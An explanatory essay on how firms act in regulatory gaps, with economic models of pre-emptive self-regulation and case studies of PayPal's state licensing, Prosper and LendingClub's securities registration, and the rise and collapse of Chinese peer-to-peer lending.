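# How firms behave before the rules arrive: online finance, crypto, genetic tests, drones and frontier AI

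## What a regulatory gap is and what firms can do in one

A regulatory gap is a period in which a technology is on the market but no binding rule covers it, or the rule is unclear, unenforced or not yet in force. Online payment companies, sellers of crypto tokens, genetic testing firms, commercial drone operators and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have all spent years in such gaps. While a gap lasts, firms decide for themselves how much care to take. Some restrict themselves more than the law requires, while others profit from the absence of a rule. Occasionally, a practice that one company chose to adopt later becomes law.

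Gaps open partly because lawmaking is slow. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, uses "hard law" for binding rules that a government adopts by formal procedure. In the United States, that procedure typically includes hearings, public comment and a cost-benefit analysis, and a product can go through several generations before it is complete. Thierer, like many scholars of technology law, calls this lag the "pacing problem".

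Speed is only part of the explanation. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) point out in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* that every regulatory programme presumes a certain kind of business. Fire-safety rules for lodging presume something like a 500-room hotel, with staff who can meet the fire chief and arrange an inspection. A homeowner who lets a spare bedroom ten days a year and works full-time elsewhere is not that kind of business, even if everyone agrees that her guests should be able to escape a fire.

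There are four common kinds of gap. In the simplest, no rule exists. *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the example of in vitro fertilisation, which let one woman give birth to another woman's genetic child. Policymakers then had to work out rights and duties that nobody had needed before. Sarah Light, one of Biber's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that even in such a gap, contract, property and tort law (the law of compensation for harm) may deal with some of the effects.

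In other gaps, an old rule may apply, but nobody has ruled on whether it does. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has fought cities across the world over whether taxi law covers it. Biber and colleagues call this an "end-run" and illustrate it with an imaginary taxi company that sells its cars to its drivers, dispatches the drivers through an app and announces that it is no longer a taxi company.

A regulatory gap can also arise when a rule exists but nobody enforces it. Many hosts on Airbnb, the home-rental platform, break public restrictions on short lets. Edelman and Geradin (2016) observe in *Spontaneous Deregulation* that many successful platforms ignore laws that appear to rule out their business. Sometimes an agency announces that it will hold off on enforcing a rule that it says it could enforce, a decision lawyers call enforcement discretion.

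Finally, a rule may have passed without yet binding anyone. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, in April 2016 but gave companies until May 2018 to comply.

A firm's risks depend on the kind of gap. Where no rule exists, the main risks are lawsuits and a future statute. Where an old rule may apply, a court can decide that the firm was breaking it from the first day and is liable for years of past business. Where a rule exists but isn't enforced, the next head of the agency may start enforcing it. Where a rule is pending, the firm knows its text and start date and only has to decide whether to comply early.

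### Telling over-compliance, arbitrage and de facto standards apart

Over-compliance means doing more than the law in force requires, whatever the motive. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business, its legal form or its location so that a stricter rule does not apply. A de facto standard is a practice that most firms follow, or that others expect them to follow, though no law requires it.

An observer needs a different comparison to identify each. For over-compliance, she compares the firm's conduct with the law in force, which is hard when people still disagree about what that law is. Suppose a ride-hailing firm checks its drivers' records, but less thoroughly than taxi law demands. The firm is breaking the law if taxi law covers it and over-complying if it doesn't, and only a court can settle whether it does.

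She considers arbitrage the more likely explanation when a company has changed its contracts or registered address but the customer gets the same service at the same risk. Biber and colleagues propose much the same test: the less a new business resembles the old one, the more legitimate its claim that the old rules do not apply to it. Even if the claim is legitimate, the business may still cause the harm the old rules were meant to prevent. A company can also grow under an exemption that lawmakers wrote for small operations. US civil-rights law, for example, has long exempted people who let a few rooms in their own homes. Light discussed such exemptions alongside a study in which people with African American-sounding names were 16% less likely to get an Airbnb rental.

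A de facto standard can be seen only in what other firms do. Film ratings in the United States are a familiar example. The industry's own association runs the system, which keeps minors out of adult films. According to Thierer, newer standards form when officials bring companies and other interested groups together, the participants agree on best practices, and industry representatives sign up to them. A standard has probably taken hold when new entrants adopt it without being asked and a firm that drops it has to explain why.

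These comparisons don't reveal firms' motives, and an important one is to make binding rules less likely or milder. Voluntary restraint with this aim is called pre-emptive self-regulation. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, sees it in the decision by JUUL, a maker of vaping devices, to restrict store sales of sweet and fruity flavours. On this reading, JUUL hoped to avoid a ban on all flavours or on store sales, though it could as easily have said that it wanted to protect teenagers. Timing is the best evidence of motive available to outsiders. If a firm restrains itself while a bill is advancing and stops when the bill fails, the restraint was probably a response to the bill.

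### When restraint pays

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models such restraint for pollution. Consumers want cleaner production, but organising and lobbying for a law is costly. Firms first choose how far to cut emissions voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to enter politics. If they do, lobbying by both sides determines a mandatory standard. Firms often do best by cutting emissions just enough that lobbying for a law would cost consumers more than they could still gain from it. Consumers then don't lobby, and firms make a smaller cut than the law would have required.

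Consumers can benefit from pre-emption too. They could have lobbied for a stricter law but chose not to, because the voluntary cut was worth more to them than the law minus the cost of getting it passed. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which pre-emption leaves both sides better off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. The argument requires consumers to know what firms are actually doing. If a firm can fake the cut, consumers give up lobbying and get nothing in return.

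The three economists also found that firms cut toxic chemical releases more in US states with higher membership of conservation groups, which the economists used as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. That fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that customers and neighbours in those states dislike pollution and complain about it directly.

For a single firm the decision comes down to a short sum. Let c be the cost of the voluntary step and L the cost of the rule to the firm. Let p₀ be the probability of the rule if the firm does nothing, p₁ the probability if it takes the step, and g any gain in sales or avoided liability. The step pays if

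c < (p₀ − p₁) × L + g.

If a rule would cost a firm $50 million, a step that lowers the chance of the rule from 60% to 40% cuts the rule's expected cost from $30 million to $20 million, so the step is worth up to $10 million even if it brings no new customers. If part of the work would also count towards compliance and save $5 million when the rule arrives, the step is worth up to $2 million more, because there is still a 40% chance of the rule.

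The calculation gets worse when several firms share the threat. Suppose five firms each face the same $50 million rule, the step costs each of them $6 million, and each firm that joins lowers the probability of the rule by four percentage points. If all five join, the probability still falls from 60% to 40%.

| Firms taking the step | Probability of the rule | Expected cost to a firm that joins | Expected cost to a firm that stays out |
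|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | n/a | $30 million |
| One | 56% | $34 million | $28 million |
| Four | 44% | $28 million | $22 million |
| All five | 40% | $26 million | n/a |

Each firm expects to pay $26 million if all join and $30 million if none does. But joining costs a firm $6 million and lowers its own expected bill by only $2 million. Each firm therefore saves $4 million by staying out, whatever the others do, so none joins if the choice is left to them.

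The scheme can still work in two cases. In the first, one firm is big enough to lower the probability substantially by itself. If it could cut the probability by fifteen points, the step would be worth $7.5 million to it, so it would pay the $6 million even if its competitors paid nothing. In the second, the public gives no credit for partial membership, so the probability falls only when all five firms join. Any firm that leaves then returns the probability to 60% and raises its own expected cost from $26 million to $30 million. Each firm is better off staying in, provided it trusts the other four to do the same. Trade associations, which can watch members and expel them, exist partly to create that trust. So do self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their members, usually under a government agency's supervision.

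### Why a firm may want the rule

All of this assumes that the rule hurts the firm, but some firms would benefit. Suppose a firm already does what a proposed law would require. Compliance would cost it $2 million in paperwork, but its competitors' costs would be high enough to shift $15 million of business to it. Its L is minus $13 million, so every ten-point increase in the probability that the law passes is worth $1.3 million to it. Such a firm lobbies for the law and wants the text to match its own practice as closely as possible, since each departure reduces its advantage.

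A firm may even exceed legal requirements to trigger tougher regulation and raise its rivals' costs, an idea that Dana and Nadler (2019) take from earlier economic theory in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. They also note that exceeding the requirements to prevent a rule can backfire, because a regulator may demand more from a company that has shown it can be green, making the eventual rule more expensive. A company that announces it will exceed the law may therefore be trying to stop a rule or to get one. Its position on the bill itself is usually better evidence of its aim than the announcement.

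### Does voluntary action lower support for regulation?

Pre-emption works only if the people who would push for a rule relent. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. In the experiments, which covered six environmental issues, participants first said how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about something companies might do voluntarily and stated their support for the strict measure again.

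The researchers varied the voluntary programme's depth (containers with 70% or 30% recycled content) and breadth (every company in the industry or half of them). Even fairly modest programmes weakened support for the strict rule in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part.

Malhotra's own summary reports simulations in which the side favouring regulation won 68% of cases when firms took no voluntary action, 16% when they ran a broad but shallow programme, and 4% when the programme was broad and deep. Narrow programmes, whether deep or shallow, made only a slight difference. If we treat these figures as the chance that a rule passes, which is generous, then by the calculation above the shallow industry-wide programme is worth up to $26 million to a firm facing a $50 million rule, and going deep adds only $6 million. An industry that reasons this way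 will put its effort into signing everyone up to something easy. Malhotra similarly concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may well work, which is a reason to have third parties audit companies and publicise what they find.

The experiments included activists and officials, which is a strength because these people draft petitions and rules and might have been expected to see through a shallow offer. But all three groups judged a description of a programme, not a record of whether companies had kept to it. Asking people the same question twice, and giving them a reason to soften in between, may also have encouraged them to soften. This does not affect the comparison between broad and narrow programmes, since people shown either kind answered twice. Stated support is also not the same as a vote in a legislature.

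In two studies, Dana and Nadler found what looks like the reverse. Announced changes in corporate practice could raise public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political leanings. The difference may come from the rules each team asked about. Malhotra and colleagues asked about a rule much stricter than what the companies were offering, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone adopt the practice companies had just adopted, such as selling cage-free eggs. A voluntary step may weaken demand for anything beyond it while making the step itself easier to turn into law. Both findings would be compatible with a general preference for public rules, which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found for AI in seven countries.

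### What to ask of each case

In the sum above, everything except g depends on how credible the threat of rules is. If nobody expects a rule, p₀ is close to zero and firms gain almost nothing from the government by restraining themselves. Pressure can also come from elsewhere. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models firms, activists and regulators together. In the model, firms without an active regulator restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, while firms with one do it to pre-empt public rules. Self-regulation saves the administrative cost of a rule but also causes delay, so where firms behaved well for a while, the law may have come later than it otherwise would have.

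Conduct in a regulatory gap differs in how easily outsiders can see it. A firm can't change anyone's mind about regulation with steps that outsiders can't see, and it faces no consequences for failures that stay hidden. Anyone can check that a website has a privacy policy, but it takes an audit to learn whether the company follows it. An AI developer's tests of an unreleased model are even harder to check from outside.

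It also matters who is harmed. Customers who lose money can leave and sue, which makes g large and provides some of the restraint a regulator would. People who never bought anything, such as those living under a drone's flight path, can do much less, so little besides the threat of a rule restrains a firm that harms only them.

The last question is whether firms can leave. If a company can move its registration abroad for $8 million and keep its customers, a rule that would otherwise cost it $50 million will cost it at most $8 million. Lowering the rule's probability from 60% to 40% is then worth $1.6 million to the company instead of $10 million. A crypto exchange may be able to move this way, but a business that photographs roofs in Ohio by drone has to operate there.

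## Online payments and lending in the United States, 1999 to 2009

PayPal opened its online payment service in October 1999. A customer entered the recipient's email address and an amount, then paid from a credit card, a bank account or a PayPal balance. The recipient could withdraw the money, use it for other payments, or leave it in the account and earn a return. In an *S-1* (2002), the form a company files before selling shares to the public, PayPal reported 15.4 million accounts at the end of March 2002. It moved $1.46 billion in the first quarter of 2002, up from $46 million in the first quarter of 2000.

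### PayPal and the states

Customer balances made PayPal hard to classify. American states license banks, which take deposits, and separately license money transmitters, which pass money from one person to another. PayPal passed money along, but by September 2001 it also owed its customers $140 million that they had not yet withdrawn or spent. It pooled this money in bank accounts and short-term securities and earned interest on it, much as a bank would, but it made no loans. PayPal (2002) told investors in its February prospectus that it acted "solely as an agent and custodian and not as a depositary".

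Several states doubted that PayPal could operate without a licence. California and Idaho had been asking for two years whether it was an unauthorised bank, Wolverton (2002) reported for CNET. In February 2002, days before PayPal sold shares to the public, Louisiana asked it to stop serving the state's residents until it had a licence. New York, which accounted for 6.4% of PayPal's payment volume, told the company it was running an unlicensed banking business. Regulators in nine other states and the District of Columbia thought it needed a licence, according to a news report that circulated on a mailing list as *Paypal info* (2002). The share sale still raised $70.2 million, according to CNN/Money's *PayPal IPO raises $70.2M* (2002).

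PayPal then asked the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, for its opinion. A PayPal spokeswoman said in Neowin's *PayPal gets boost from FDIC in regulatory fight* that the company wanted federal insurance for its customers' money. In March the FDIC concluded that PayPal "does not physically handle or hold funds", according to its letter, which the news site AccessWDUN quoted. The opinion helped PayPal argue that it was not a bank, but it did not bind the states. New York's banking department changed its position in June and decided that PayPal was not engaged in illegal banking. It reserved the right to revisit that decision if the business changed, and urged the company to apply for a money transmitter licence. California granted one on 24 September 2002, nearly three years after the service opened.

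In February 2002 PayPal began moving American customers' balances into FDIC-insured bank accounts, except for money that customers had put in its money market fund, and gave up the interest. That interest had brought in $955,000 in the third quarter of 2001, about 3% of PayPal's revenue. This looks like over-compliance, and it made customers safer. But it also strengthened PayPal's claim that real banks held the money, and the FDIC accepted a version of that claim in March.

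The share sale also helped PayPal with licensing. States require money transmitters to hold a minimum amount of capital, and PayPal's early investors had bought preferred stock, which looked like debt on the company's books. In September 2001 PayPal had a shareholders' deficit of $187 million. The preferred stock turned into ordinary shares when the company went public, and that change would have produced positive equity of $93 million even without any new money. John Muller, PayPal's general counsel, said in American Banker's *PayPal Veterans Share State Licensing War Stories* that meeting the states' capital rules was part of the reason for the offering.

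The card networks imposed stricter discipline. Because PayPal was not a bank, it could not join Visa or MasterCard and had to follow their rules as a merchant. In early 2001 MasterCard imposed a $313,600 fine because too many cardholders were disputing payments, and PayPal ended up paying it. PayPal cut the number of disputes, and the money it set aside for fraud and similar losses fell from 1.2% of payments in the third quarter of 2000 to 0.42% in 2001. It bore most of those losses itself, so it would probably have tried to reduce them even without the fine. For comparison, the California Department of Financial Institutions (2005) settled with PayPal for $225,000 after an investigation that came three years into the company's licence.

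Licensing became the norm for payment companies. PayPal now lists money transmitter licences from states across the country, and payment start-ups go through the same process. PayPal met the sponsor of a California bill to lower the capital requirement, even though the requirement burdened its rivals. Muller said PayPal had "the same dog in the fight" as start-ups, since it wanted to launch new services and buy new companies. In December 2025 PayPal applied to set up its own bank in Utah, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *PayPal applies for banking license* (2025).

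### When is a loan a security?

Prosper and LendingClub, two Californian websites, let members of the public lend to one another. Prosper made its first loans in November 2005 and LendingClub in June 2007. Similar sites opened in Britain, China and other countries.

Borrowers on Prosper asked for between $1,000 and $25,000 over three years, without collateral, and named the highest interest rate they would accept. Lenders saw the borrower's credit grade but not their name. They bid to fund parts of the loan, and the interest rate was set at the lowest rate that all the winning bidders would accept. A bank then made the loan, and Prosper passed it on to the lenders as separate notes, each entitling its holder to part of the repayments. If the borrower stopped paying, the lenders took the loss. LendingClub worked in much the same way but set interest rates by formula.

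If such a note is a security, like a share or a bond, the Securities Act of 1933 forbids selling it to the public without an exemption or an effective registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments. To register, a company must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over misstatements or omissions in it. Both companies at first believed that they resembled a banking intermediary and belonged under banking rules, according to Future Nexus' *A Look Back at the Lending Club and Prosper Quiet Periods* (2011).

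The Supreme Court has set two tests for whether something is a security. Under *Howey* (1946), which the SEC later applied to crypto tokens, a contract is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits solely from the efforts of others. Under *Reves* (1990), a note is presumed to be a security unless it closely resembles certain exempt kinds, such as a note for a consumer loan. Courts judge the resemblance by the parties' motives, how widely the seller offers the note, what the public would take it to be, and whether other rules already protect the buyer.

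In its order against Prosper, the SEC (2008) found that the notes met both tests. Lenders put up money and bore the whole risk of loss. They depended on Prosper to run the auctions and collect the debts, which they could not have collected themselves because they never learned who the borrowers were. Prosper's website had compared its returns with those of stocks and bank deposits. Nothing else protected lenders if a borrower lied about a job or income, which Prosper did not verify.

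Whether Prosper's loans were securities was less clear than the SEC's order makes it seem. A lender's profit depends mainly on whether the borrower repays, and the borrower isn't running an enterprise. Smith pointed out in *If It's Not Broken, Don't Fix It* that the SEC had dealt with only one side of the transaction. It considered the lenders' motives but not the borrowers'. Many borrowers wanted to pay off credit cards, and under *Reves* a consumer purpose counts against calling a note a security. Prosper settled, so no judge considered these points in that case.

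### Two firms, one question

LendingClub stopped first, announcing on 7 April 2008 that it would take no new lenders, and no new money from existing ones, until it had finished registering its notes. It kept lending to borrowers with its own funds. The next day Prosper said, in a statement printed in Finovate's *Lending Club Abruptly Shuts Down Peer Lending*, that its own structure complied with state and federal law. Prosper had over 650,000 members at the time and had arranged more than $130 million in loans.

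Yet Prosper had filed a registration statement with the SEC in October 2007, six months before LendingClub's pause. It also applied to regulators in Missouri on 31 October and Connecticut on 8 November. Judging only by these dates, Prosper seems to have been the first to file.

In 2007, Prosper applied to open a market where lenders could resell their notes to one another, according to *Person-To-Person Lending* (2011) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It did not try to register the notes it was selling to lenders every day. American Banker's *How Secondary Market Could Morph Prosper* described the same plan at the time, though a Prosper spokeswoman would not explain why the company had filed. The Connecticut Department of Banking's *Consent Order* (2012) describes the 2007 application and the registration that took effect in July 2009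 as a single filing that Prosper amended along the way. Prosper seems to have converted its plan for a resale market into the registration it had needed from the start.

The episode makes it harder to argue that Prosper had never thought about securities law, because a company that expects to register the resale of a note has reason to ask whether the original sale must be registered too. The pending application did not give Prosper permission to sell, but the company arranged another $67 million of loans in the first nine months of 2008.

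Prosper stopped sales on 15 October, the same week that LendingClub reopened, and closed to borrowers as well. On 24 November the SEC ordered it to cease and desist from selling unregistered securities. Prosper agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings and paid no fine to the SEC. It reopened on 13 July 2009.

The table gives each firm's total lending since launch, from figures that the companies supplied to GAO.

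| End of | Prosper | LendingClub | Next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | $90.0 million | $1.3 million | Prosper files for a resale market |
| March 2008 | $129.5 million | $14.8 million | LendingClub closes to lenders |
| September 2008 | $175.6 million | $19.4 million | LendingClub reopens, Prosper closes |
| June 2009 | $178.6 million | $43.0 million | Prosper reopens |
| December 2009 | $187.5 million | $76.6 million | |
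| December 2010 | $214.4 million | $202.9 million | LendingClub overtakes Prosper |
| March 2011 | $225.9 million | $248.9 million | |

In the six months when only Prosper was open to lenders, it arranged $46 million of loans, while LendingClub lent less than $5 million of its own money. Over the next nine months, LendingClub made almost $24 million of loans, while Prosper made $3 million before it closed. Prosper averaged about $5 million a month before the shutdown and about $2 million a month from its reopening to the end of 2010. According to Magee's *Peer-to-Peer Lending in the United States* (2011), LendingClub overtook Prosper in January 2011.

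The shutdown does not explain all of this, because Prosper's early lenders had also done badly. *It Ain't Broke* (Lo, 2016) reports that by 2009 Prosper had written off more than 20% of the loans it made before 2008, while 8.5% of LendingClub's were in default, though LendingClub's figure covers less than $5 million of loans. Prosper had accepted subprime borrowers with credit scores as low as 520. GAO reported in 2011 that the average annual return was minus 3% on all Prosper loans since the launch and above 11% on loans made after it reopened, though the newer loans had had less time to go bad. Prosper had also used the closure to raise its minimum score to 640 and rebuild its credit checks. The SEC regulates disclosure and does not set lending standards, so these changes were Prosper's own decision, though it made them while regulators had it shut.

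Prosper paid little in fines. State regulators, who police securities alongside the SEC, formed a working group of about 20 jurisdictions in 2008. They announced a $1 million settlement on 1 December and found that Prosper had failed to give investors information such as its own financial statements, according to *Prosper Marketplace Inc. Enters Settlement With State Securities Regulators* (2008) by NASAA, the regulators' association. Each state could accept or refuse its share, and by the end of 2010 Prosper had paid about $429,000 to 32 states, or about 0.25% of the $174 million in loans that the SEC counted.

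A larger risk came from the lenders, since buyers of an unregistered security can sue to get their money back. Finovate called this the one major hurdle remaining after the settlements. It may be why Prosper was careful about what it conceded. In a consent order with the California DFPI (2013), the state's financial regulator, Prosper conceded that notes it had offered from 13 July 2009, the day it reopened, were securities, but it did not concede this for any earlier note.

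Both firms lost customers by registering. Before 2008 they had served lenders in almost every state. By April 2011, 20 states had approved neither company, some because their regulators judge whether an investment is fair as well as whether the seller has described it properly. Lenders gained a market where they could resell their notes. But the notes' new legal form made them creditors of the platform, so they could lose money if it went bankrupt, even if their borrowers kept paying.

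### Did registration shut out newcomers?

Smith argued that the SEC should have left the market alone to mature, even if the firms were practicing regulatory arbitrage, because the cost of registration would deter new entrants. Future Nexus put that cost at more than $1 million in legal fees alone. Loanio, a newer rival, appeared to halt operations within days of the order, according to the blog post *Prosper in violation of SEC; Loanio to halt operations* (2008). Lo lists Virgin Money and Pertuity among the platforms that folded soon afterwards. The financial crisis may explain some of the exits. Zopa, a British company, left the United States in October 2008 and told GAO that credit conditions were the main reason.

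GAO's interviews support the critics on one important point, that Prosper and LendingClub had built up their borrowers and lenders before they registered, whereas a new company would probably have to register before it opened. According to Lo, such a start-up is trapped because it needs investors to pay for registration, customers to attract investors, and registration to serve customers. The two survivors therefore owed part of their position to the months or years in which they had sold notes without registering. One former executive told GAO that the burden of state rules was a key reason for leaving the business.

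SEC chairman Mary Schapiro defended registration in a letter to GAO, writing that it gave investors the information they needed and legal remedies if that information was false. GAO's evidence on the first claim is mixed. SEC staff and both companies agreed that lenders were unlikely to read the daily filings about individual loans, because the websites already showed the same information. The filings did give lenders a permanent record on which they could base a lawsuit. But they also put borrowers' privacy at risk: GAO checked 275 loan listings in the public filings and found 47 with details, such as an employer and job title, that might identify the borrower. Registration also did not make lenders' returns comparable between the companies, because each used its own formula to calculate them.

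Congress had asked for the GAO study in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the financial reform law that followed the crisis. The House of Representatives had passed an earlier version of the bill that would have exempted online lending from federal securities law and put it under the new consumer finance bureau. GAO compared that proposal with the existing arrangement and recommended neither. By then, Prosper and LendingClub were wary of a switch because they had already paid to adapt to the SEC's rules.

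Lo defends the SEC against its critics by noting that the two companies' lending rose from $871 million in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2013. But he also reports that they held 98% of the market in 2014, roughly as the critics had predicted. He points to a 2013 rule that lets newcomers advertise unregistered notes to an unlimited number of wealthy investors. That rule lowers the barrier to entry, but only for companies willing to turn away the ordinary savers these sites were started to serve. On this evidence, registration protected the incumbents but did not stop the market from growing.

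It is easier to tell whether lenders needed a regulator. The SEC later penalised Prosper for overstating returns to tens of thousands of investors over almost two years, according to the SEC's *Silicon Valley Company Settles Fraud Charge for Misstating Returns to Investors*. This is stronger evidence for treating Prosper's notes as securities than for requiring their registration, because the law against securities fraud also covers unregistered securities.

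### Did LendingClub over-comply?

LendingClub stopped selling notes in April 2008, seven months before the SEC's order, and at a real cost. On the SEC's reading the notes were securities all along, and Smith thought the same reasoning plainly covered LendingClub. On that view, LendingClub had been selling unregistered securities for ten months, and its registration was not over-compliance. It is better described as having read the law correctly before its rival did and begun to obey it.

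LendingClub also had less to lose by stopping. It had arranged under $15 million of loans, and each further month of sales would have added to the amount lenders might later reclaim. Prosper had arranged nearly nine times as much. Stopping in April would have cast doubt on all of those sales, which probably made Prosper's own reading of the law more attractive. Future Nexus thought that LendingClub "saw the writing on the wall". State regulators formed their working group that year, so LendingClub may have had some warning.

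LendingClub did exceed its obligations on a smaller matter. Five states required Prosper's lenders to have either an income and a net worth of at least $70,000 each, or a net worth of at least $250,000. LendingClub adopted the same test in every state where it sold notes except California and Kentucky, which had set their own. This was easy to do, since lenders only had to declare that they qualified and nobody required the company to check.

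## Online lending in China, 2007 to 2020

Online lending between strangers began in China in 2007, when the website Paipaidai started matching borrowers with savers. For the next eight years, anyone could open such a site without a licence or minimum capital, and no regulator was specifically responsible for the business. Platforms usually registered as consultancies. Chinese platforms lent about $147 billion in 2015, the year the government issued its first guidelines for them. By comparison, the US platforms Prosper and LendingClub had together arranged about $195 million of loans when the SEC acted against Prosper in 2008.

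The table's figures come from *Lessons from The Rise and Fall of Chinese Peer to Peer lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) and *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021), which took them mostly from the data site Wangdai Zhijia.

| Year | Platforms operating | Lending in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50 | $0.5 billion |
| 2012 | 200 | $3.2 billion |
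| 2013 | 800 | $15.9 billion |
| 2014 | 1,575 | $37.9 billion |
| 2015 | 2,595 | $147 billion |
| 2016 | 2,448 | $310 billion |
| 2017 | about 2,000 | $415 billion (2.8 trillion yuan) |
| 2018 | 1,021 | $273 billion |
| 2019 | 369 (November) | $140 billion |
| 2020 | none (mid-November) | |

No definitive count of platforms exists. Officials put the peak at about 5,000, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020).

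It was odd for a government that told its banks how much interest they could pay to leave the lending sites alone. Chen, Kavuri and Milne suggest two reasons. First, officials seem to have let the platforms grow on purpose, as a new source of money for small firms. State-owned banks lent mainly to state-owned and large private companies, and in one survey only 4% of small firms used a bank to finance investment. Many borrowed informally from people they knew until a crisis in the city of Wenzhou hit that market in 2011, and the platforms took off the next year. Second, officials thought the sector was too small to do serious damage and believed they could close it if the experiment went badly.

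Both reasons are inferences from how officials behaved. Regulators' ignorance may also have played a part. A local official in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the national banking regulator knew little about what the platforms were doing.

Platforms attracted savers easily because most offered between 12% and 24% a year, while banks paid about 3.3%. They had little reason to restrain themselves in the hope of avoiding rules, because the government was openly encouraging online finance. China already had laws against taking deposits without a licence and raising money by fraud, so the regulatory gap was partly a lack of enforcement. Many platforms grew by doing things that a bank would have needed a licence to do.

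### How a matchmaker became a bank

Chen, Deakin and colleagues interviewed executives, lawyers, judges and officials in several Chinese cities between April 2017 and December 2018 and deposited 27 transcripts. Many interviewees worked in the industry, so their complaints about regulators need some caution. Their accounts of how platforms made money are more believable because they made the industry look bad.

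In its original form, a platform only matched lenders with borrowers, and lenders bore the loss if a borrower didn't repay, as on Prosper. It was hard to attract lenders on these terms in a country where most adults had no credit score.

Platforms therefore began to promise that they, or a partner guarantee company, would repay the lender if the borrower defaulted. That moved the risk of default onto companies with little capital. In mid-2014 the average platform had registered capital of about 24 million yuan ($3.8 million), and most had between 5 million and 20 million. A platform with 20 million yuan that guaranteed 500 million yuan of loans would lose all its capital if 4% of the loans went bad and it recovered nothing.

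Many platforms also stopped matching lenders with borrowers. They signed separate contracts with each and pooled the money, so a lender who thought she had lent to a shopkeeper had actually lent to the platform.

Some platforms made loans first and then looked for lenders to fund them. One Shenzhen executive described a well-known company that had more than 10,000 staff promoting it on the street. In his example, the company lends 100 million yuan to 10,000 borrowers at 30% a year, bundles the loans, and sells the bundle to savers at a 10% return. The difference covers defaults and leaves a profit if there are not too many. Some platforms also sold savers products that fell due before the underlying loans did, so they needed money from new savers to repay earlier ones.

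A company that does all this is effectively an unlicensed bank. The interviewers call the arrangements "transactional ambiguity" because lenders, borrowers and regulators often could not tell who had contracted with whom or who owed what. They treat it as a form of regulatory arbitrage, since platforms avoided deposit rules by leaving the legal nature of their business unclear.

Competition spread repayment guarantees. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, argues that the more platforms there are, the more each gains by offering a guarantee, particularly when some lenders trust any guarantee. By 2016 almost every platform offered one. The Shenzhen executive thought a platform that only matched lenders with borrowers was "doomed", because the middlemen who supplied the loans kept most of the profit while lenders blamed the platform for defaults. Regulators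 banned these guarantees when they issued detailed rules.

### Ezubao and the rules

Ezubao began raising money in July 2014 and was one of the best-known platforms in the country when it failed in December 2015. It had taken more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people. About 95% of the projects on its site were fake, and its chairman admitted at trial that the company had made projects up. Its advertising suggested that the government endorsed it. Huang puts the unpaid sum lower, at 38 billion yuan, perhaps because earlier investors had received some of the money as returns. Tens of thousands of people protested, some outside central government offices in Beijing.

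The government had begun to act before the collapse. In July 2015 it published guidelines on internet finance, but the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2022) notes that these were high-level principles that left the detail to later rules. Draft rules for lending platforms appeared on 28 December 2015, according to Gide's *China Releases Draft P2P Lending Rules for Public Comment* (2016). The banking regulator and three other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, in August 2016.

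The Interim Measures restricted platforms to their original role of matching lenders with borrowers. Platforms could not accept deposits or guarantee repayment. They had to keep customers' money with a commercial bank and register with the local financial authority. An individual could borrow no more than 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million yuan across all of them. About 95% of platforms failed to meet the requirements, according to Caixin's *Is China’s Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End?* (2019), though most expected to fix their problems and stay open.

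Registration never worked, and regulators missed the first deadline of June 2018. In August they issued a 108-point checklist and moved the deadline to December, which they also missed. In April 2019 the press obtained a draft rule that would require a national platform to hold 500 million yuan of capital and set aside 6% of each loan against lenders' losses. The set-aside came close to reviving the guarantee that regulators had banned in 2016, this time with money reserved to back it. Regulators never officially published the draft.

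In November 2019 officials issued a notice on turning platforms into small-loan companies within two years. South China Morning Post's *China’s once-booming lending industry must close within two years, government notice says* treated the notice as an order to every remaining platform, while Chen, Kavuri and Milne thought it left the choice to the platforms. Either way, only 29 platforms remained in June 2020 and three at the start of November, according to China Banking News, and by the middle of that month there were none.

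### Was it the waiting or the rules?

Many accounts blame the collapse on the long wait for rules. The best evidence that supervision would have helped comes from *Monitoring Fintech Firms* (Chen, Hu and Zhang, 2023), which measured the driving distance from nearly 6,000 platforms to their local regulator's office. Platforms farther away were more likely to collapse, more likely to end in fraud and less likely to close in an orderly way.

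A fraudster might choose a distant address, so the researchers looked for changes in distance from government offices that platforms had not chosen. When the Hangzhou city government moved its offices in October 2016, platforms that ended up farther from them began to collapse more often than platforms in other cities. When a new subway station opened near a platform, its risk of collapse fell. Local leaders also visited distant platforms less often.

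The Hangzhou test has a weakness. The city was a centre of the industry, so anything else that hurt its platforms after 2016 would look like an effect of the move. A subway station may also help a business in ways unrelated to inspections. Still, the results of the different tests are consistent, and they show that closer supervision prevented some collapses, which is slightly different from showing that earlier rules would have.

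*The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China* (Huang and Wang, 2021) attributes the collapse to "regulatory dysfunction" rather than business failure. The central government did too little while the market grew and then cracked down after the crisis, and nobody settled which powers belonged to local officials.

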